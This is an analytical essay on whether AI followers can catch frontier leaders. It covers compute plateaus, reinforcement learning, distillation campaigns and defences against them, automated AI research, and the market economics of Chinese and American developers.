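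### Gaps during a plateau

The log log condition assumes that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. If both budgets are flat, the leader's and follower's compute grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays fixed. The boundary then moves from log log C to log C, so gaps close on any measure that grows more slowly than log C. On a measure that is linear in log C, the gap stays constant. For a tenfold lead, for example, log 10C − log C is the same at every C. On measures that grow faster than log C, such as task length, the gap still widens.

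If the follower also keeps raising its budget, the compute ratio R falls. On a measure linear in log C, the gap is proportional to log R, so it shrinks as the ratio falls and reaches zero at parity. With equal methods, the gap on every other measure also reaches zero at parity, but it doesn't always decline steadily.

The table shows this for a leader with a flat budget and a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles its spending every year. The last column shows the gap if the follower's budget stays flat too.

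| Gap between leader and follower | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years, follower's budget flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Loss | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Success rate on one-hour tasks (percentage points) | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (points) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Longest task with an even chance of success (hours) | 7 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 58 |

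All of these numbers are modelled under the assumptions that both developers get the same chips and methods, that the leader starts at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and that its model has a 50% chance of finishing a ten-hour task.

The index row comes from dividing the frontier's gain of 14 points a year by its annual growth in effective compute, which gives about 12 points for every tenfold increase. This conversion is rough because it attributes all improvement in models to effective compute. At that rate, a leader with a flat budget would gain about 7.5 points a year, roughly half the present speed. The measured gap for open-weight models in early 2026 was 8 points, less than the 12 that a tenfold compute gap implies, which again suggests that followers get some of their capability without the compute it would normally require.

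An index is also harder to interpret than hours or error rates. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. If so, a gap that shrinks from 12 points to 5 shows that the follower got closer, but not that it closed more than half of the gap in capability.

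The last row uses the time horizon metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's older estimate that this horizon doubles every seven months. Combined with their paper's growth rates for compute, that estimate implies that the horizon rises roughly with the square root of effective compute.

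The gap in hours grows for about two years after the plateau begins, even though the follower is catching up in every other row. This is because both horizons are getting longer, and a smaller percentage of a much longer horizon can still be more hours. The gap then falls sharply as the follower approaches parity with the leader. If the follower's budget stays flat, the gap in hours reaches 58 after three years, while the gap on one-hour tasks falls from 15 percentage points to 3.

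Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon so that progress is roughly linear. If both budgets were flat, the gap would stay constant on that scale, while in hours it would grow rapidly. Hours are the better unit if the value of AI work rises in proportion to the length of the task, and the logarithm is better if each doubling of that length adds about the same value.

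The square root is also uncertain. The step-by-step theory predicts a much weaker relationship, in which ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks only 1.4 times as long, rather than about three times. Recent data suggest a stronger relationship. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the horizon has lately been doubling every 3.5 months. If growth in effective compute explained all of that, the horizon would be roughly proportional to effective compute. The gap in hours would then start larger and keep growing for almost three years.

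### Reinforcement learning changes what models learn

Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence because human-written text contains a limited number of skills. As models grow, the new skills they learn are rarer and narrower, and each adds less. But developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A model can learn things this way that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not hold in that case.

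Loss isn't enough to turn a compute gap into a capability gap, because it measures only the pretrained model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress must have come from later stages of training.

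Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much of models' progress isn't reflected in their loss. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each, and fitted the reasoning models' index scores to loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress doesn't show up in loss.

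This weakens the convergence argument considerably, because two models can have almost the same loss and be more than a year apart in ability. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning favours the leaders. All of Ivanov's models were open-weight, so followers were making these gains too.

Reinforcement learning has also used little compute so far compared with pretraining, which is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But the compute used for reinforcement learning is growing quickly, so it can't stay small. Later GPT models will probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5 did, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

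Once reinforcement learning is a large expense, the compute ratio should matter for it too. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that reinforcement learning yields far less information for the same compute than pretraining, where every token gives the model something to learn from. A developer with few chips will therefore get fewer useful lessons into its model. However, if reinforcement learning is less efficient by a constant factor, leaders and followers are affected equally, and a tenfold compute gap produces no larger a capability gap than before. The capability gap would widen only if returns to reinforcement learning diminished more slowly than returns to pretraining.

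The adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning may also have given progress a one-time boost. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks this down by company and finds that the pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower that adopts a new method a year late would fall behind for that year, whatever its compute, and then improve at a similar pace.

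### When a small lead decides the outcome

In a contest, a small advantage can be enough to win. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to running, where a tiny difference in speed decides the race. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where one side's argument has to beat the other's.

Whether a capability has a ceiling depends partly on whether the opponent is improving too. In chess, a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power no longer matters against human opponents. But a stronger program still beats a weaker one.

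A standard way to model contests gives each player a strength, S. The leader's chance of winning is then

S_leader / (S_leader + S_follower)

Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which strength rises as a power of training compute. If that holds, the leader's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of its compute to the follower's. For example, if strength rises with the square root of compute, a leader with ten times the follower's compute wins 76% of the time, and that stays true after both have become a million times stronger. Diminishing returns therefore don't help the follower catch up in win rate, although they do help it catch up in loss.

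A plateau helps only if the follower keeps spending. As the compute ratio falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, the leader's chance of winning falls from 76% to 69%, 61% and 53%. If luck plays some part, then, the follower is competitive well before parity. But if a customer always gives the whole contract to the model with the highest score, the leader keeps winning until the follower overtakes it.

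The objection has limits. Gundlach and colleagues note that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play, which is possible in a board game but hard to define in trading or cyberwarfare. Many uses of AI also aren't contests. If a follower's model translates a manual correctly, it is just as useful even if the leader's model translates it slightly better.

Even with equally good models, a developer with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues mention this as an advantage that leaders keep after performance hits a ceiling. It matters for tasks that depend on the amount of work done, such as searching a large body of software for flaws, and it shrinks only as fast as the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's.

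## Allowing for copying, distillation and automated research

The calculations so far assume that leaders and followers use equally good methods. But followers copy the leaders, so they can build models that are nearly as good long before they have nearly as much compute. Leaders have also begun to use AI systems to do research, which could keep them ahead even after followers match their compute.

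Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

### Inventing and reproducing methods

A shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for savings. DeepSeek, for example, invented a simpler form of reinforcement learning and a way to shrink the memory a model needs while it writes an answer. Testing a risky idea in a small training run also wastes less money if the idea fails.

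But the leaders' advantages are probably bigger. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger runs. Leaders also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects leaders to find new methods faster than followers.

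Reproducing a known method is easier than inventing one. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system from little more than an outline of the design. The team's version used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

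Reasoning models spread just as quickly. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 took 4×10^25, so DeepSeek may have needed only a tenth of the compute. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added little further training. But R1 came close to OpenAI's models on only some benchmarks, and few methods have saved as much compute as reasoning did.

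Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At the present pace, the leader roughly doubles its effective compute in that time. On a flat budget, it would gain only about 40%, so a spending plateau would make copying more effective. But leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that reproducing methods could make up for a tenfold gap.

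A follower could save the most on experiments, because if it already knows what works, it doesn't have to pay to find out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese start-ups that published their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Spending on final training runs |
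|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A developer that could skip every experiment could pay for OpenAI's final training runs with a tenth of OpenAI's research budget. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai came close to that. MiniMax spent 35 times less than OpenAI on research compute but only 15 times less on final runs, so it made up more than half of its disadvantage. Z.ai made up much less, spending 23 times less than OpenAI on research compute and 18 times less on final runs.

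Even MiniMax's result is uncertain. Its share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the training cost of the largest of these, at between $5 million and $51 million. They consider the evidence on catching up inconclusive.

### What distillation can transfer

Of copying, distillation and automated research, only distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, clearly helps followers more than leaders. DeepSeek showed how well it works by distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens.

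| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

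The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA Diamond. Anyone who judged distillation by MATH, the easier test, would greatly overestimate its benefits. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred times on MATH.

The savings are smaller across a broad range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. In direct comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which was probably distilled from it, only 56% of the time. Small distilled models do worse when a task needs a lot of factual knowledge.

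Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. The index scores give a rough check. Open-weight models were 8 points behind in early 2026 instead of the 12 that a tenfold gap implies, and that 4-point difference is equivalent to about twice as much compute. A start-up with a fiftieth of the leader's compute would be expected to trail by 20 points, so being only 8 behind would be equivalent to about 11 times as much compute. Epoch AI's estimate falls between these two figures.

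Distillation also can't give a follower's model skills that the leader's model lacks. For its model to do long tasks, the follower has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

### Distillation from American models in 2026

The known scale of distillation grew sharply during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

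By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Alibaba alone made over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and, according to Anthropic, saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from resellers. Most of the developers wanted Claude's written reasoning more than its final answers, because reasoning learned on one kind of task carries over to others.

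A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) goes further, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and linking data from Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3. But the request logs show only how much data the companies took, not how much it improved their models. The agencies also include Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. Grok 4 came out six months after the original R1, so it can only have helped with later versions. Both accusers have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government wants to justify its controls.

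Anthropic responded by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, using classifiers to detect patterns typical of distillation, and requiring suspicious accounts to verify their identity. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gave the equivalent figure for reasoning tokens, a 10- to 100-fold reduction.

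The difference between 90% and 99% matters. The next table shows how long each company would take to collect 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, if it kept trying at the rate Anthropic observed.

| Company | Before the defences | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Half a day | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| DeepSeek | 1 day | 9 days | 3 months |
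| Moonshot | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| Z.ai | 4 days | 6 weeks | 13 months |

A 90% cut would be little more than a nuisance. After a 99% cut, Moonshot and Z.ai would need most of a year or longer, and the model they were copying would be out of date by then. These are rough estimates, because a raw exchange may be worth less than one of DeepSeek's selected examples, and modern training for long tasks may need far more examples.

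Distillers can also switch to other models. Z.ai gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Defences therefore work much better if all the leaders adopt them. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 suggests that the defences have begun to have an effect.

### Why copying slows down near the frontier

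Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower's progress with a simple equation, as part of a study of how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It is fast when the follower is far behind and has a lot to copy, and it slows in proportion as the gap shrinks. On its own, diffusion would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it, so the follower has to close the last part with its own research.

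If the leader stops completely and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, a gap of G takes this long to close:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months, twice its lag, to catch a leader that has halted. Both numbers rest on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan took the 12 months from that judgement and chose the parameters to reproduce it, which produced the 81%. In the simplified version of the model, the same 12 months would imply a diffusion share of 94% for a follower four months behind and 58% for one eight months behind.

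The example does show how much the source of a follower's progress matters. All the followers in this table start six months behind, and all but the last start at the same speed.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 |
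| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because both now have more compute than the leader had then. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at 32% of the leader's speed. At that speed, Gan's equation gives a diffusion share of 55% and a catch-up time of about 8.6 months.

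A spending plateau would slow the leader but not stop it. If the leader keeps improving at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. It closes completely only if the follower's own research is faster than the leader's progress. Suppose a follower is 8 index points behind, both improve by 14 points a year, and Gan's 10.6% applies to index points. The follower then gets about 10 of its 14 points from diffusion and 4 from its own research.

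Now suppose the leader's budget levels off, its progress falls to 7.5 points a year and the follower's own research slows in proportion. The gap shrinks from 8 points to about 4, mostly in the first year, even though the compute ratio stays the same. If the follower spends enough to keep its own research at the old speed, the gap settles at about 3 points. The capability gap can therefore narrow well before the compute gap does. But if both slow in proportion, the follower stays about seven months behind.

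Defences against distillation affect this remaining gap much more than the time needed to catch a halted leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens that time only from 12 months to 14.9, because most of the follower's progress at the end comes from its own research. If the leader keeps moving, halving diffusion doubles the gap at which the follower stops gaining.

### When AI does the research

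In April 2026, Epoch AI described the leaders' gains from automating their own research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence in November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

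METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the estimate of 1.9 depends on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

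To double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by far more than a factor of two, because their work is only one input. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress through better methods alone requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Cotra allows the factor to range from 2 to 3, so labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help, and Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

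Kwa (2026) estimated a lower bound from different data. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. OpenAI has also measured an effect, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up its research but performing unevenly across tasks.

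These numbers make it possible to estimate when automated research would outweigh a closing compute ratio. Before the acceleration, algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.8 times a year. Let s be the speed of a developer's progress in methods as a multiple of that old pace, and g the yearly growth in the follower's spending while the leader's stays flat. If nothing leaks between them, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows when

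2.8^(s of leader − s of follower) > g

The leader's multiple has to be at least 0.7 higher than the follower's if the follower doubles its spending every year. The gap has to be at least 0.4 if the follower multiplies its spending by 1.5 each year, and at least 1.1 if it triples its spending.

METR's main estimate meets the test for doubling. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, Cotra's conversion puts Anthropic at 2.1 to 2.4 times the old pace, a margin of 1.1 to 1.4. METR's lower figure of 1.4, for all developers, gives a margin of only 0.5 to 0.6, so the follower would slowly gain on the leader. Both results assume that the follower gets no help from AI. If AI sped up the follower's methods by 50%, the leader's margin on the main estimate would fall to between 0.6 and 0.9, roughly the break-even point.

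Followers get help, some of it from the leaders' own products. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, while Z.ai used it to write tasks and grade training data. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best models private, which also stops anyone from distilling them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. Leaders can also slow followers by keeping their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

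Automated research might keep the leader's models improving just as fast during a spending plateau. If compute grew only as fast as hardware improves, methods would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as they used to for effective compute to keep growing nearly 15-fold a year. Anthropic may already have reached that rate, but it did so while its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, and a flat budget would leave fewer chips for testing the extra ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that finding doesn't extend to a plateau in 2028.

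Automation also makes the compute ratio more important. In Cotra's simple model, a leader with ten times the compute and an equal number of human researchers has about 3.2 times the research capacity. If AI does nearly all the work, and each developer runs as many AI researchers as its chips allow, the leader has ten times the researchers as well as ten times the compute, which gives it ten times the capacity. That advantage is largest at the start of a plateau and shrinks as fast as followers add chips.

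At parity the follower can run as many AI researchers as the leader, and only their quality still differs. The leader could stay ahead if its private models were better at research and helped it build better ones faster than followers could copy them. If this research speed-up stopped growing, diffusion would limit the lead to a fixed size, as in Gan's equation. The lead would keep widening only if research kept accelerating or if secrecy prevented most copying.

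## Assessing the effect on competition

When followers nearly match the leaders' capabilities, customers gain alternatives and sellers find it harder to charge much more than their costs. That makes expensive training less profitable for both groups. In 2026, Chinese developers sold models about six months behind the frontier at a small fraction of the leaders' prices and won much of the routine work. But Anthropic and OpenAI still took most of the revenue and grew very fast.

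### How similar models squeeze profits

Training is a fixed cost: it is the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. Serving costs rise with use, but they are low for each task. Suppose a task costs 20 cents to serve and a follower sells it for 25 cents. Suppose also that the leader's model fails on 2% of tasks, the follower's fails on 5%, and each failure costs the customer $50 of staff time. The leader's greater reliability is worth 3% of $50, or $1.50 a task, to the customer, so the leader can charge up to $1.75.

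If the follower's failure rate falls to 3%, the difference in reliability is worth only 50 cents per task, and the leader can charge at most 75 cents. The leader's profit per task falls from $1.55 to 55 cents. To recover the cost of a $500 million training run like Grok 4's, the leader would need to complete about 910 million tasks instead of 320 million. If the models were equally good, competition could push both prices towards 20 cents, and neither developer would recover its training costs.

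A developer in that position would keep selling, because it has already spent the training money and any price above 20 cents still earns it something. But it would spend less on training the next model.

When several companies sell the same model, its developer can lose most of the traffic within weeks. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models and the companies that host them. A day later, 12 other companies were selling it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, according to an Epoch AI study described by Zhang in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The same study estimates that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. Competition between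 different developers' models should be milder, because those models are never identical.

The Cournot model, a standard tool in economics, gives a rough idea of how many developers can survive. Identical sellers choose how much capacity to build and then sell all of it at the market price. If customers spend a fixed total of S a year and there are n sellers, the margin before fixed costs is 1/n and each seller earns S/n². If each has to spend F a year on research and training, the number that can break even is:

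n = √(S/F)

If total sales are $100 billion and each developer has fixed costs of $11 billion, three developers can break even at a margin of 33%. If sales quadruple and fixed costs stay the same, six developers can break even at a margin of 17%. If fixed costs also quadruple, the number stays at three.

Frontier AI has so far been closer to that last case. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a bigger market need not attract more firms if the existing ones can win customers by spending more on quality. A plateau would stop this escalation and make room for more developers, but only if sales kept growing. If the leaders stopped raising their budgets because sales had stalled, the number of developers would stay the same.

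Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected intense competition behind the frontier but thought the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one seller can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Their later *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale that still push the market towards concentration. The market in 2026 supports their prediction about competition behind the frontier. There is no monopoly at the frontier yet, though two companies earn most of the money.

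### Cheap models and growing revenue for the leaders

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much cheaper than its American rivals but more expensive than other Chinese models, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. By October, 26 companies were selling access to it, most for $9 to $15 per million output tokens (*Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Moonshot then released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (*Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

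Those prices may leave little profit. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test of K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Renting the server would cost about $17.70 to process a million input tokens and generate a million output tokens. Moonshot charges $12 for the same number of tokens from K3.1 Pro, so it either serves the model much more cheaply than in this test or loses money on it.

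Many American companies have adopted Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The investigators concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Kimi and GLM models. At one point that month, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

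This adoption has earned the developers little money. Bot Mutiny noted that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. The next table shows the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates of annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve), as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

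| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Company value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | Not given |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Not given |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | Not given |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | $50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Not given |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $163 |

The six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as the two American ones. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, and Zhang puts DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion, but neither point changes the comparison much. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been only $9 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

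The leaders can charge far more for each unit of work. Rhodium found that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the strongest Claude models, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Anthropic took about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter in May with about 11% of the tokens. That means it earned about six times as much per token as the average for everyone else.

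These prices make sense if customers use the best models where mistakes are expensive and cheap ones for everything else. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Demand was also growing so fast that the leaders could lose share in routine work and still sell more.

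Followers couldn't have served many more customers in 2026. Moonshot stopped accepting new users after K3's release because it lacked computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). The leaders' strong revenue that year is therefore weak evidence of how they would do during a plateau, when followers might have more chips and better models, and the market might be growing more slowly.

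### Whether thin margins would stop the followers

Thin margins haven't stopped the followers so far, because investors pay for much of their development. MiniMax kept only 17.9% of its revenue after direct costs in the first half of 2026 and spent 2.5 times its revenue on research, Huxiu reported. Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) by selling shares, over twice its annualised revenue. In October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). That is 12 to 24 times its annualised revenue, depending on the revenue estimate used.

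Investors pay more for a dollar of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's because they expect much faster growth. If they lost confidence, DeepSeek would have the best margin to rely on. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants the equipment that serves customers to pay for itself within ten months. Equipment that does so and lasts five years earns six times its cost, leaving a margin of about 83% after depreciation. Zhou cites a report that DeepSeek's actual margin was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. On annual revenue of $0.5 billion to $1 billion, that margin would leave about $400 million to $800 million, roughly enough for one training run as expensive as Grok 4's but not for the research behind it.

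Other followers have backers who don't need a quick profit from models. ByteDance and Alibaba have large businesses outside AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. The committee wants to restrict these companies, so it has a reason to stress state support, but such support would matter a lot in a credit squeeze.

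Even with this backing, Chinese spending may not grow fast enough to close the gap soon. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates China's AI investment at 15% to 20% of the American level and projects that it will rise about 29%, from 932 billion yuan in 2026 to over 1.2 trillion in 2027. At that rate, China would need six or seven years to match American yearly spending, even if American spending stopped rising.

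A plateau caused by nervous investors would therefore probably remove several independent start-ups within a year or two, while large companies and state-backed developers carried on. The survivors could then raise their margins again. Customers would get very low prices for a period, then have fewer sellers to choose from.

### What could protect the leaders at equal training compute

A follower that matches the leader's training compute may still be unable to serve as many customers, and may pay more to serve each one. Matsuoka estimates the difference in cost by measuring the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data out of a chip's memory, because memory speed usually limits how fast a model can generate text.

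A new Nvidia GB300 costs about $2.75 an hour, of which $2.35 is the purchase price spread over four years. It moves 15.8 petabytes an hour, at 17.4 cents per petabyte. An older H100 that its owner has already paid off moves 6 petabytes an hour and costs only 32 cents an hour to run, or 5.4 cents per petabyte. The new buyer therefore pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte. Matsuoka expects this ratio to fall to 1.9 in 2027 and return to about three or more by 2029, as owners pay off today's new chips.

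This exaggerates the advantage during a shortage. An owner who uses an old H100 to sell cheap tokens gives up the rent it could earn, so the chip's true cost is close to the market rent. Old chips would hold prices down only if there were too many of them, as there might be after a plateau caused by weak demand. Anthropic and OpenAI would also get little of the advantage, because they rent their chips.

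Long-term chip contracts could help or hurt the leaders. In a shortage, they keep capacity away from rivals, but if prices fell, they could lock the leaders into expensive chips while followers bought cheaper ones. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google in April 2026 alone. Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's commitments total about $1.15 trillion, though this figure mixes signed contracts with looser announcements.

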